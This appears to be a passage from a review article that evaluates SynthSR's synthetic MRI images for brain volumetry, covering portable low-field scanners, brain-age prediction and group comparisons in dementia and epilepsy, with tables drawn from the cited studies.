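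The scanner manufacturer can matter too. *Reliability of multi-site UK Biobank MRI brain phenotypes* compared scans of the same eight volunteers at four sites. The one GE scanner produced noisier T1-weighted images with less contrast than the Siemens scanners in every participant, while structural measurements hardly differed between the Siemens sites.

Searches of PubMed and arXiv found no comparable test of SynthSR between vendors, between 1.5 and 3 tesla, or with volunteers who travelled between hospital scanners. Isolating the effect of field strength would require controlling for other differences between scanners. Alelyani, Gameraddin and colleagues (2026) compared a 1.5-tesla and a 3-tesla scanner in Saudi adults, without SynthSR, in *The efficacy of multisite MRI scanners for total brain volume measurements*. The scanners also differed in vendor and scan settings, so a difference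 in volume could be due to field strength, vendor or settings.

### Why portable scanners are a harder case

Nearly all the evidence on field strength comes from ultra-low-field scanners, mostly the Hyperfine Swoop. Its 64-millitesla magnet is about 47 times weaker than a 3-tesla one, so it picks up far less signal. *PhyMRI-SR* sets out the resulting trade-off. For a given scanner and settings, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) depends on the voxel volume V and on N, the number of measurements that the scanner averages:

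SNR ∝ V × √N

A typical portable T1-weighted scan has voxels of 1.6 × 1.6 × 5 mm, or 12.8 cubic millimetres. With 1 mm cubic voxels, the signal would be 12.8 times weaker relative to the noise. Restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio would take about 164 (12.8²) times as many measurements, so a 4.4-minute scan would last about 12 hours.

The weaker field also changes the T1 of each tissue and therefore the contrast between tissues, so portable scans differ from hospital scans in contrast as well as sharpness. *Super-resolution of portable low-field MRI in real scenarios* (Laguna, Schleicher and colleagues, 2022) reports that networks trained on downsampled high-field scans fail to generalise to real low-field ones. SynthSR has a separate low-field option for this reason.

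### From 11 adults to 70 young people

*Quantitative Brain Morphometry of Portable Low-Field-Strength MRI Using Super-Resolution Machine Learning* (2022) was the first test of the low-field network. Its final sample was 11 adults with an average age of 49.5, each of whom had portable T1- and T2-weighted scans and a conventional scan at 1.5 or 3 tesla. Volumes from the synthetic images correlated highly with those from the conventional scans, and the paper calls this a proof of principle. With 11 people, even a correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.97.

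In a later, larger test, a separate group in Boston (Cooper, Hayes and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging the gap*) scanned 70 people aged 9 to 26 on a portable Swoop scanner and a 3-tesla Siemens scanner. They ran FreeSurfer on the portable scans both directly and after processing each person's T1- and T2-weighted pair with SynthSR. The table compares both sets of results with the 3-tesla scans.

| Measure | Correlation, direct | Correlation, SynthSR | Average difference, direct | Average difference, SynthSR |
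|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total brain volume | 0.60 | 0.97 | −37.0% | −9.4% |
| White matter volume | 0.32 | 0.92 | −33.8% | +1.8% |
| Cortical volume | 0.67 | 0.86 | −46.4% | −19.4% |
| Subcortical grey matter volume | 0.66 | 0.88 | −32.5% | −11.4% |
| Cortical surface area | 0.76 | 0.90 | −45.8% | −0.4% |
| Intracranial volume | 0.82 | 0.85 | −10.1% | +1.3% |
| Mean cortical thickness | −0.05 | 0.14 | +0.9% | −12.9% |

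The gains in correlation were statistically significant for all measures except intracranial volume and mean cortical thickness. Without SynthSR, the average thickness was almost exactly right, but the measurements could not be used to tell whose cortex was thicker, so the average needs to be reported with the correlation. SynthSR made the average less accurate and improved the correlation only slightly. It did help in some regions, such as one in the right temporal lobe where the correlation rose from −0.18 to 0.43.

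The ICC for total brain volume also reached 0.97, even though SynthSR's volumes were too small by 114 mL on average, with limits of agreement of 52 to 175 mL. The reported score must be the form of the ICC that ignores a constant shift. An absolute-agreement ICC would be this high only if brain volume had a standard deviation of about 460 mL between people, which is several times the actual value.

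In the Erlangen patients, SynthSR made the brain 46 mL too large on average, but here it made the brain 114 mL too small. The two studies used different measuring programs and people of different ages, so the scanner is not the only possible cause. Still, a correction worked out on hospital scans could increase the error on portable ones.

Cooper's team also tested whether more scanning would help by collecting six pairs of portable scans per person, in three orientations, which took 52 minutes. Averaging all six pairs without SynthSR raised the correlation for total brain volume only from 0.60 to 0.69. With SynthSR, six pairs did no better than one on any global measure, and slightly worse on surface area. A single pair, which takes about nine minutes, therefore seems to be enough for these measurements.

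### Patients with Alzheimer's disease

Cooper's team excluded people with neurodegenerative diseases, although portable scanning might be especially useful for them. In *Portable, low-field magnetic resonance imaging for evaluation of Alzheimer's disease*, Sorby-Adams, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested outpatients with mild cognitive impairment or dementia due to Alzheimer's disease. They report that hippocampal volumes agreed with conventional MRI when the portable scans had isotropic voxels of 3 mm or less. A 3 mm isotropic voxel has a volume of 27 cubic millimetres, about twice that of the standard portable voxel. If voxels this large are adequate for measuring the hippocampus, the standard voxel's elongated shape may be a bigger problem than its volume.

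A conference abstract from the same group, Kimberly's *Portable, Low-field MRI for Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), gives more detail on the design, which included 45 patients (average age 73) and 23 controls (average age 64). The team processed the portable scans with the low-field version of SynthSR, measured volumes with SynthSeg, and used WMH-SynthSeg for white matter lesions. The portable and conventional scans were taken about eight months apart on average, with a standard deviation of 12 months. A brain with Alzheimer's disease can shrink noticeably in that time, so some of the disagreement between the scans could be real change.

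The patients came from a memory clinic in Boston and the controls from an emergency department at Yale. A difference between the two groups could therefore reflect disease, the nine-year age gap, or the site. ComBat would not solve this problem, because removing the difference between sites would also remove the effect of disease. According to Mass General Brigham's *Portable MRI shows promise*, one co-author founded Hyperfine and owns shares in it, though the company had no role in the study.

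### A competitor trained on the same two scanners

A team at Monash University in Australia trained a network called LoHiResGAN on matched pairs of portable and 3-tesla scans. *AI improves consistency in regional brain volumes* (Islam, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared it with SynthSR in 50 healthy adults. The study used the robust version of SynthSeg to measure every image, including the 3-tesla reference. The table shows the average differences from the reference.

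| Structure | 3-tesla volume | Portable, direct | SynthSR | LoHiResGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 562 mL | −7.1% | −2.1% | −1.1% |
| White matter | 482 mL | −1.6% | −0.3% | +1.1% |
| Lateral ventricles | 16.9 mL | +54.0% | +55.0% | −0.2% |
| Inferior lateral ventricles | 0.9 mL | −50.6% | +77.5% | −4.5% |
| Thalamus | 15.3 mL | −11.4% | −8.7% | −0.4% |
| Putamen | 11.6 mL | −20.4% | +1.5% | −1.3% |
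| Hippocampus | 8.6 mL | −15.8% | +7.0% | −1.5% |
| Amygdala | 3.9 mL | −22.4% | −4.3% | −1.3% |
| Pallidum | 3.5 mL | −38.2% | +7.6% | 0.0% |

SynthSR brought most structures closer to the reference, but it left the lateral ventricles 9 mL too large, an error no smaller than on the untreated scans. The correlation of 0.99 for the ventricles in the large Boston hospital test could not have shown such an excess. Enlarged ventricles are a common sign of brain shrinkage, so a healthy person could appear to have lost tissue.

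LoHiResGAN had a large advantage over SynthSR because it was trained on the other 42 members of the same cohort, scanned on the same two machines. It could therefore learn how the two machines' images differ, whereas SynthSR was not trained on images from either. The comparison shows what a hospital with its own matched scans might achieve, but not how LoHiResGAN would perform elsewhere. Islam and colleagues also warn that a network trained on healthy brains could miss disease. The paper's regression equations contradict its average volumes, and the averages are safer to rely on.

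### Brain age on two portable scanners

*Brain-age in ultra-low-field MRI*, by Biondo, Bennallick and colleagues (2026), is the study that comes closest to a travelling-volunteer test of SynthSR. Brain age is the age that a program predicts from a person's scan after training on healthy people. Researchers use the gap between predicted and actual age as a marker of brain health. Predicting brain age tests SynthSR indirectly, because a program can predict age well without an accurate volume for any particular structure.

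The scans came from 23 healthy adults aged 20 to 69 in London, whom Váša, Bennallick and colleagues (2025) had scanned for an earlier study of portable MRI. Each person had T1- and T2-weighted scans on a 3-tesla GE machine, then on a portable Swoop scanner at the same site and, within 36 days, on an identical Swoop at another hospital. The team analysed 573 images, counting every contrast, orientation and processing method.

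They first combined the coronal and sagittal portable scans into one image with voxels of about 1.5 mm, then ran version 2 of SynthSR on it with the low-field option. The five brain-age programs work quite differently:

- BrainageR uses maps of grey matter, white matter and fluid.
- PyBrainAge uses cortical thickness, surface area and volumes from FreeSurfer.
- DeepBrainNet examines 80 slices separately and takes the median prediction.
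- MIDI has one network for T1-weighted scans and another for T2-weighted ones, which learned from 23,302 routine hospital scans.
- SynthBA learned from simulated scans with random contrast and resolution, much as SynthSR did.

The table shows the average error in predicted age at the first site and the absolute-agreement ICC between the two portable scanners. PyBrainAge appears twice because it gave different results with FreeSurfer's standard recon-all and with recon-all-clinical.

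| Program and scan | Error at 3 tesla (years) | Portable, no SynthSR | Portable, SynthSR | Retest ICC, no SynthSR | Retest ICC, SynthSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainageR, T1 | 5.0 | 11.8 | 7.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| PyBrainAge, T1, recon-all 7.4 | 7.1 | 12.4 | 9.3 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| PyBrainAge, T1, recon-all-clinical 8.0 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| SynthBA, T1 | 8.2 | 12.9 | 8.2 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
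| SynthBA, T2 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| MIDI, T1 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 13.2 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| MIDI, T2 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 13.8 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| DeepBrainNet, T1 | 6.5 | 19.3 | 13.8 | 0.87 | −0.07 |

Guessing the average age for everyone would give an error of about 12 years, because the participants' ages were spread fairly evenly. BrainageR was hardly better than that on the plain portable scans, but with SynthSR it was one of the four best combinations. The other three were PyBrainAge with both recon-all-clinical and SynthSR, and SynthBA and MIDI, each on T2-weighted scans without SynthSR. These four had retest ICCs of 0.97 to 0.99 and errors of 6.7 to 8.2 years across the two sites.

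SynthSR worsened SynthBA's and MIDI's predictions from T2-weighted scans. For MIDI, this may be partly because the synthetic image looks T1-weighted, so the team had to switch to MIDI's T1 network, which was trained on only 1,551 scans. Biondo and colleagues suggest that, more broadly, programs trained on varied or simulated scans can handle portable scans without conversion, while those trained mostly on research scans need the image made more like their training data. They say a separate study would be needed to confirm this.

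Good agreement between scanners does not make a prediction accurate. After SynthSR, MIDI's predictions from T2-weighted scans agreed closely between the two scanners (retest ICC 0.97) but were wrong by about 14 years. DeepBrainNet's performance varied between sites, even with the same people and scanner model. On synthetic images made from T1-weighted scans, the correlation between its predictions and actual age was −0.06 at one site and 0.65 at the other.

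Comparing the two portable scanners was also an easy test, because they were the same model and ran the same software. Agreement between the portable and 3-tesla scans was lower, with an ICC of 0.72 to 0.92 for the best four combinations. For PyBrainAge, the confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.91, so almost any level of agreement is possible. The study had only 23 people and did not formally test differences between programs, so the ranking could easily change in another sample. The study team included developers of SynthSR and SynthBA.

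### The high-field scan behind the portable results

The software aligned the coronal and sagittal scans to each person's 3-tesla scan before combining them. A clinic that relies on a portable scanner would not have a 3-tesla scan. The alignment could also have made the images from the two portable scanners agree better, because both were aligned to the same 3-tesla scan.

Biondo and colleagues think the 3-tesla guide is unlikely to have had a large effect. A later correction to the original dataset paper replaced the guide with a standard template, and the regional brain measurements changed only slightly. The team did not repeat the brain-age analysis with the corrected images, but they had already tested SynthBA on single portable scans, without the combining step. On coronal T2-weighted scans, the error was about 7 years and the retest ICC was 0.99, as good as with the combined images.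 On sagittal T2-weighted scans, the error rose to 11 to 12 years.

These results are reassuring for SynthBA but less so for SynthSR, which the team ran only on combined images. In this dataset, they did not test how well the SynthSR combinations would work on a single portable scan without a 3-tesla guide.

### Does direct segmentation fail at 64 millitesla?

*PhyMRI-SR* says in its supplement that SynthSeg fails on 64-millitesla scans, but gives no figures. Its developers trained their own network for those scans instead. *UniField++* (2026), which introduces another enhancement method, compared SynthSeg's labels for portable scans with those for 3-tesla scans of the same people. The average Dice overlap was 0.57 before the portable scans were enhanced and 0.80 afterwards. These scores come from the project's internal test data and the original version of SynthSeg, so other scanners or versions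 could give different results.

In the Monash data, the robust version of SynthSeg returned volumes from the untreated portable scans, but it made the pallidum 38% too small and the lateral ventricles 54% too large. In the London study, recon-all-clinical, which relies on SynthSeg for its volumes, passed every quality check on the combined portable images. PyBrainAge then predicted age from them with an error of about 8 years, slightly less than from the 3-tesla scans. SynthSeg therefore does not always fail at 64 millitesla, but even when it returns every volume from a single portable scan, those volumes may be badly wrong.

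The case for WMH-SynthSeg is stronger because it is built to handle low-field scans. However, its high correlation for the hippocampus in 12 people cannot rule out a bias like those in the Monash study.

### CT scans

CT scans differ more from SynthSR's standardised MRI output than any MRI scan does. Grey and white matter typically differ by only 5 to 10 Hounsfield units on CT. That is about a tenth of the range even after SynthSR limits it to 0 to 80 units, and the noise in a routine head scan can be nearly as large as the difference. The fluid-filled ventricles stand out much better, so their volume should be easier to recover than the thickness of the cortex.

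The tests of SynthSR in Boston, Erlangen, Munich, London and Melbourne all used MRI as input, so their error figures don't show how accurate it is on CT. The closest evidence comes from a related network, BrainFM, whose synthetic T1 was much less accurate from CT than from a T1-weighted scan. A convincing test would compare volumes from CT and high-resolution MRI scans taken within a few days of each other in the same people.

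### Children, very old people and the rest of the world

SynthSR was trained only on adults, the youngest aged 18. In the Boston youth study, errors in cortical thickness after SynthSR were larger in younger participants, with a correlation of −0.59 between age and error. Errors in cortical volume also tended to be larger in younger participants, both with and without SynthSR. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the adult training data may be partly responsible, but also that the contrast between grey and white matter changes as the brain matures. Only 18 of the 77 people they recruited were under 18, and none was younger than 9, so the study provides no evidence about infants, in whom this contrast can be reversed.

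Developers are building separate tools for children. *ULF-Synth* (2026) enhances children's low-field scans and tests the result by training a new segmentation network on the enhanced images. This tests whether enhancement makes segmentation easier to learn, but not whether an existing program would give the right volumes. *Asymmetric Paired-Annotation Learning for Multi-Structure ULF Pediatric Brain MRI Segmentation* (2026) skips enhancement. It trains on 63 of the 79 labelled cases from a public challenge and keeps 16 for development tests. Each case has one set of outlines from a high-field scan and another that an expert edited to match what is visible in the low-field scan. Where the two differ, a network that matches the high-field outline has to infer a border that the low-field scan does not show.

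SynthSR's training set includes no one older than 82. The oldest participant was 81 in the Monash study and 69 in the London one, and the Alzheimer's patients had an average age of 73. None of these studies reports separate results for people in their late 80s or 90s, whose brains often have both severe shrinkage and extensive white matter damage.

Most of the participants lived in North America or Europe. The exceptions include the Monash study and the Japanese dementia study, both from wealthy countries with many conventional scanners. A reader study from Nigeria concerns diagnosis from the images rather than measurement. In Boston, only 4 of the 70 young people were Black. Evans, Harper and colleagues (2026), in *The potential of low-field MRI for global dementia care*, expect dementia to increase most in low- and middle-income countries, which are also poorly represented in research.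 Portable scanners are most attractive where conventional ones are scarce, but any local check of SynthSR would require a matched high-field scan, which is hardest to get in those places.

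## Do real disease effects survive, and do false ones appear?

In a comparison of patients with healthy people, SynthSR could hide a real difference by making diseased brains look more normal than they are. It could also create a false difference if its errors differ between the groups. Teams in Boston, Munich, Liverpool and Hiroshima have tested this in people with dementia or epilepsy.

### How filling gaps can change a difference

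The less a scan shows of a structure, the closer SynthSR's estimate tends to be to the size that was usual in training. In a simple model, a share w of the estimate comes from the patient and the rest from typical anatomy:

estimated volume = w × true volume + (1 − w) × typical volume

Suppose the two hippocampi typically total 7 mL and w is 0.7. A healthy person's true volume of 7.2 mL is then measured as 7.14 mL, and a patient's true volume of 6.2 mL as 6.44 mL. The true difference of 1.0 mL shrinks to a measured 0.7 mL.

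Researchers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to describe how well a measurement separates two groups. The curve plots the share of patients correctly flagged against the share of healthy people wrongly flagged at every possible cut-off. For hippocampal volume, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient has a smaller hippocampus than a randomly chosen healthy person. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the groups do not overlap.

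In the example, everyone's volume moves towards 7 mL by the same proportion, so nobody changes rank and the AUROC stays the same. The AUROC falls only if the errors vary enough between people to change their order. An unchanged AUROC therefore does not show that the difference in millilitres has survived.

A false difference can appear when the error depends on something that differs between the groups, such as age, disease or type of scan. In Singer and colleagues' Erlangen data, SynthSR made the hippocampi slightly too large in healthy volunteers and slightly too small in patients with multiple sclerosis, so the measured difference between the groups grew from 0.45 to 0.80 mL.

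### The developers' Alzheimer's test

Iglesias and colleagues tested SynthSR on 50 people with Alzheimer's disease and 50 controls, chosen at random from a large public research project, with an average age of 73. Each person had a 1 mm MPRAGE scan and an axial FLAIR scan with 5 mm slices. The team made a synthetic T1 from the FLAIR scan, then used FSL to measure the hippocampus in both the synthetic T1 and the MPRAGE scan. They excluded four people whose MPRAGE scans FSL failed to segment.

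On the real scans, the patients' median hippocampal volume was 543 cubic millimetres below that of the controls, and the AUROC was 0.81. On the synthetic images, the difference was 481 cubic millimetres, about 11% smaller, and the AUROC was 0.76. The patient's hippocampus therefore measured larger than the control's in about one in five patient–control pairs on the real scans and about one in four on the synthetic images.

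With the drop in AUROC from 0.81 to 0.76, a study using synthetic images would need about 1.5 times as many people to detect the difference between groups equally reliably. If volumes followed a bell curve in both groups, these AUROCs would correspond to differences of 1.24 and 1.00 standard deviations. The volumes did not follow a bell curve exactly, so the estimate is rough. A hospital archive could easily supply the extra scans.

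The team also trained a network on matched pairs of real FLAIR and MPRAGE scans, which reached an AUROC of 0.78. More than half of the loss may therefore come from information missing in the FLAIR scan, which no network could recover. A version of SynthSR trained without simulated lesions scored 0.75, so there is no sign that training the network to erase lesions also made it erase shrinkage. With about 50 people per group, however, each AUROC has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.10. Comparisons between the networks are more precise because they processed the same people's scans, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 still mean little.

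The test supports using SynthSR to compare hippocampal volume between groups when everyone has the same type of scan. It was a favourable case, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus considerably and SynthSR's training data included brains with the disease.

### Smaller differences in the Munich patients

Riedel and colleagues had only ten people per group, but they covered more of the brain and included frontotemporal dementia, which mainly shrinks the frontal and temporal lobes. The table, calculated from the paper's group averages, shows how much smaller the patients' volumes were than the controls'. A negative number means the patients' volume was larger.

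| Structure and disease | Real T1 | Synthetic, from 1 mm FLAIR | Synthetic, from 4 mm FLAIR | Synthetic, from 4 mm T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampi, Alzheimer's | 0.68 mL | 0.40 mL | 0.18 mL | −0.02 mL |
| Hippocampi, frontotemporal | 1.57 mL | 1.05 mL | 0.59 mL | 0.68 mL |
| Temporal lobes, Alzheimer's | 14.9 mL | 5.2 mL | 3.5 mL | 5.0 mL |
| Frontal lobes, frontotemporal | 30.7 mL | 19.5 mL | 16.1 mL | 10.7 mL |
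| Whole brain, Alzheimer's | 78 mL | 14 mL | 6 mL | −11 mL |

Every difference shrank, and two disappeared. Riedel and colleagues nevertheless saw no evidence that SynthSR had shifted volumes mainly towards the norm. They argue that in frontotemporal dementia the errors were no more prominent in the frontal and temporal lobes than elsewhere, but this seems inconsistent with their own averages. The next table shows how much larger each lobe measured on the synthetic T1 made from the 1 mm FLAIR scan than on the real T1.

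| Lobe | Controls | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | +8.5% | +12.6% | +17.5% |
| Temporal | +7.6% | +18.5% | +17.1% |
| Parietal | +5.4% | +11.8% | +7.4% |
| Occipital | +4.8% | +11.2% | +6.6% |

In frontotemporal dementia, the excess was more than twice as large in the frontal and temporal lobes, which the disease damages, as in the other two lobes. In Alzheimer's disease, it was largest in the temporal lobe. A pull towards typical anatomy would produce this pattern, and so would mistaking fluid for tissue, because shrinkage widens the fluid-filled grooves between folds. In either case, a group comparison would underestimate the disease's effect.

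The hippocampal figures are the least certain. The 0.68 mL difference on the real scans has a margin of error of about 0.7 mL, so the developers' larger test is the better guide for the hippocampus. There is no comparable larger test in dementia for the lobes or the whole brain.

The errors also affected automated diagnosis. The Munich team used a version of AssemblyNet that divides 100% between Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and normal. In patients with frontotemporal dementia, the average probability of the correct disease was 83% on the real scans but only 23 to 27% on the synthetic images, where the program tended to assign more probability to Alzheimer's disease or normal. Synthetic images made from 1 mm FLAIR scans still gave only 27%, so thick slices cannot be the main cause. Riedel and colleagues suspect that subtle features of synthetic images also distort the program's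 output. In patients with Alzheimer's disease, the probability of the correct disease did not change significantly, but it was only 53% on the real scans.

Correlations alone would not reveal such losses. *Uncertainty-Aware 3D Residual Wavelet Diffusion for Ultra Low-Field MRI Super-Resolution* tested its own method on portable scans of 11 people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. Hippocampal volumes correlated at 0.73 with those from 3-tesla scans (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.96). The paper concludes that the method preserves shrinkage, but it did not compare the patients with healthy people of the same age.

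### Subtle differences in epilepsy

Ratcliffe and colleagues tested a harder case, the subtle changes in deep brain structures that occur in idiopathic generalised epilepsy. They recruited 75 patients and 39 healthy controls of similar age and sex in Liverpool, and later excluded two patients whose diagnosis had changed. Between 2014 and 2016, everyone had two T1-weighted scans in one session on the same 3-tesla GE scanner. The reference was a 3D scan with voxels of about 1 mm, and the other was a 2D scan with 3 mm slices.

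The team analysed the 2D scan in three forms: as acquired, resampled to 1 mm by interpolation, and converted by SynthSR. They first compared FreeSurfer's measurements of each form with those from the 3D scan. The table shows the average ICC across regions.

| Measurement | Original 2D scan | Resampled | SynthSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical volume | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Cortical thickness | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
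| Volume of deep structures | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

SynthSR therefore reduced agreement compared with using the original scan. Running recon-all-clinical on the original 2D scan did not raise agreement either. Its ICC for thickness was 0.41, although its average thickness was much closer to the reference.

The team then used FSL to compare patients with controls in 14 deep brain structures, seven on each side. The 3D scans showed volume differences in the left and right pallidum. The resampled images reproduced both differences and added none. The original 2D scans showed neither, but showed one in the right thalamus. The SynthSR images also showed neither, but showed three others, in the left accumbens, right hippocampus and left thalamus.

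FSL can also test whether part of a structure's surface lies further in or out in patients than in controls, which can reveal local shrinkage or swelling when the total volume hardly differs. The table lists every such change with a p-value below 0.05 on at least one type of image. The 3D scans detected only the first six.

| Change in patients | 3D scan | Original 2D scan | Resampled | SynthSR |
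|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left accumbens, inward | 0.049 | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Right caudate, inward | 0.012 | 0.051 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Right caudate, outward | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| Right pallidum, inward | 0.025 | 0.129 | 0.138 | 0.016 |
| Left thalamus, inward | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Right thalamus, inward | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.049 |
| Right accumbens, inward | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.001 | 0.139 |
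| Left caudate, inward | 0.092 | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Right hippocampus, inward | 0.440 | 0.548 | 0.593 | 0.006 |
| Left accumbens, outward | 0.052 | 0.140 | 0.024 | 0.768 |
| Right accumbens, outward | 0.264 | 0.659 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Left amygdala, outward | 0.312 | 0.559 | 0.042 | 0.516 |
| Left caudate, outward | 0.056 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.088 |

The original 2D scans recovered four of the six changes and added three false ones. The resampled images recovered five and added five false ones. SynthSR recovered either five or six and added three false ones. Its number of recovered changes is unclear because the paper is inconsistent about the right pallidum. The table gives a p-value of 0.016 but does not mark the result as significant, and the text reports that SynthSR missed the change.

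Ratcliffe and colleagues conclude that resampled and SynthSR images are more prone to false positives than the original scans. For SynthSR, this conclusion depends on the volume tests, where it produced three false positives and the original scans produced one. In the shape tests, SynthSR produced as many false positives as the original scans and detected more of the true changes.

The evidence against resampling is stronger. The team repeated the volume tests after dividing the patients by whether drugs controlled their seizures. In 56 tests, the 3D scans showed no differences between the groups, the original scans showed one, the SynthSR images four and the resampled images 14. Chance alone would produce about three. FSL had misaligned some of the resampled images, which probably explains part of the excess.

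### How far the epilepsy result reaches

The 3D scan is an imperfect standard for deciding which differences are false. The team did not correct for the number of structures tested, and several of the 3D results were close to the usual 0.05 threshold. The pallidum volumes had p-values of 0.047 and 0.040, so neither would remain significant after correction for 14 tests. Conversely, the outward change in the left caudate counts as a false finding on the 2D scan because its p-value on the 3D scan was 0.056.

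SynthSR's result for the right hippocampus is harder to dismiss. The difference appeared in both the volume and the shape tests, while the 3D scan showed no significant difference in either (p = 0.515 and 0.440). The original 2D scan did not show it either, so it seems to have arisen during conversion or when FSL processed the converted images. Because earlier studies had linked this type of epilepsy to hippocampal changes, a researcher with only the synthetic images might have accepted the finding without further checks.

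The study used one scanner and one 2D sequence, which helps isolate the effect of processing but limits how far the result applies. The 2D scan was already T1-weighted and had 3 mm slices, so FreeSurfer and FSL could analyse it directly. With T2-weighted or FLAIR scans, or with thicker slices, analysing the original scan would be a much weaker alternative, and SynthSR might give better results.

When both groups have T1-weighted scans like these, the study's results favour comparing deep structures on the original scans. They give little support for using SynthSR to discover small, unexpected differences. Researchers who find such a difference should at least check whether it also appears in the original scans or in the subset of people who have a 3D scan.

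### Dementia scores in a Japanese memory clinic

*SynthSR-generated 3D T1-weighted MRI from routine 2D clinical images* tested a score that doctors already use for individual patients. VSRAD is a program in use at more than 3,000 Japanese medical facilities to support the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. It compares each voxel of a patient's grey matter with scans of 80 healthy people and calculates a Z-score:

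Z = (healthy average − patient's value) / healthy standard deviation

The severity score measures shrinkage as the average Z-score in the hippocampus and the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus. *Statistical Parametric Mapping and Voxel-Based Specific Regional Analysis System for Alzheimer's Disease* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) classifies scores up to 1 as little or no shrinkage, 1 to 2 as mild, 2 to 3 as moderate and above 3 as severe. A score of 2.0 or more suggests Alzheimer's disease.

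The Hiroshima team studied 75 patients with suspected cognitive decline, whose average age was 83.5. Each had a 3D T1-weighted scan with 1.5 mm slices and a 2D one with 6 mm slices on the same day, both at 1.5 tesla. The 2D scan took 105 seconds, less than half as long as the 3D scan. SynthSR produced an image in every case.

The team excluded 11 patients: five whose 3D scans were blurred by movement, four with severe shrinkage that the software mishandled, and two with strokes, one of which SynthSR had filled in. Patients who cannot lie still are the most likely to need a substitute for the 3D scan, so the results come from an easier group than the one the method is meant for.

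In the remaining 64 patients, the median severity score rose from 1.23 on the real scans to 2.06 on the synthetic images. Doctors usually suspect Alzheimer's disease at a score of 2.0 or more. Fewer than a quarter of the patients scored that high on their real scans (the upper quartile was 1.75), but more than half did on the synthetic images. A doctor using the synthetic images would therefore have suspected the disease at least twice as often in the same people.

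The synthetic images had more grey matter than the real ones (a median of 516 against 482 mL), yet VSRAD reported more shrinkage in them. A correction based on total brain volume would therefore have made the severity score less accurate. Image quality near the hippocampus might explain this, because Yamamoto and colleagues describe an experiment in which simulated movement artefacts also raised VSRAD's scores.

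### Why the ranking survived and the cut-off failed

Despite the shift, the severity score separated Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing at least as well on the synthetic images, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90 on the real scans. An invented example shows how a shift can leave the separation intact. Suppose three healthy people score 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3 on their real scans, three patients score 1.6, 2.2 and 2.7, and SynthSR adds 0.8 to every score. Every patient still scores higher than every healthy person, so the AUROC is 1 both times. But a cut-off of 2.0 flags two patients and no healthy people on the real scans, and all three patients and one healthy person on the synthetic images. A new cut-off of 2.2 would separate the groups perfectly on the synthetic images, but choosing it would require studying synthetic images first.

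The AUROCs are uncertain because they come from only 29 people with Alzheimer's disease and eight who were cognitively normal. The other patients had different forms of dementia. One normal person with an unusually high score could lower the AUROC by up to 0.125, twice the difference between the two methods. By a standard formula, the confidence interval for an AUROC of 0.90 runs from about 0.80 to 1.

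The team's formal comparison of the two AUROCs gives a confidence interval of −13.85 to 13.97 for the difference, which must be wrong because two AUROCs can't differ by more than 1. The calculation may have mixed percentages with fractions. If so, the corrected p-value would be about 0.4 instead of 0.99, which is still not significant. But with only eight normal people, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that the methods are equivalent.

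The paper's agreement table also conflicts with its table of medians. The medians show total brain volume rising by 50 mL with SynthSR, from 1,062 to 1,112 mL. The agreement table gives a typical change of −185 mL, with limits of −330 to −40 mL. If nearly everyone's volume had fallen by at least 40 mL, the median could not have risen. The changes for grey matter (−28 mL) and white matter (+128 mL) do not add up to −185 mL either. The agreement table's volume figures are therefore unusable, though its severity figures are at least compatible with the medians.

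### Cut-offs and norms belong to a type of image

Yamamoto and colleagues report that, even without SynthSR, VSRAD severity scores are about 10% lower at 3 tesla than at 1.5 tesla, and they advise adjusting the cut-offs for this. By comparison, SynthSR changed the median score by 67%.

The best cut-off also depends on whom doctors want to distinguish. Igase, Igase and colleagues (2026), in *Relation between voxel-based specific regional analysis system for Alzheimer's disease (VSRAD)*, studied 100 outpatients without dementia who were scanned at 3 tesla. A cut-off of 1.14 best separated those with poor memory performance from the rest, but it identified only 63% of the poor performers. They cite an earlier study that chose 1.57 for Alzheimer's disease. The median score on the Hiroshima patients' synthetic images exceeded all of these thresholds.

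Some of the Hiroshima patients' apparent shrinkage on the real scans could also have been normal for their age, because many of them were older than anyone in VSRAD's healthy database. Yamamoto and colleagues give the database's age range as 54 to 70, while the Hiroshima team gives 54 to 86, but many of the patients were too old for either range.

Larger databases can adjust for age. *Generalizable MRI normative modelling to detect age-inappropriate neurodegeneration* used 56,173 scans of healthy people to calculate centiles, the percentage of comparable healthy people with a smaller measurement. Its models for the hippocampus and amygdala adjust for age, sex, head size, and the combination of scanning site and FreeSurfer version. If a software version can shift a centile, converting the scan with SynthSR first could too.

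The Liverpool data give an idea of how large the shift might be. Cortical thickness on the SynthSR images averaged 2.18 standard deviations below the values from the 3D scans. If thickness follows a bell curve, a person with average cortical thickness would fall at about the 1st or 2nd centile of a database built from real scans. Nearly every region of a healthy cortex could then look abnormally thin.

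A hospital could build its own norms by running SynthSR on scans of healthy people acquired with the same protocol as its patients' scans. These norms would correct the average shift and make a fixed cut-off meaningful again, but the hospital would still need to test the cut-off on patients whose data were not used to choose it. The cut-off might also fail for scans with a different contrast or slice spacing.

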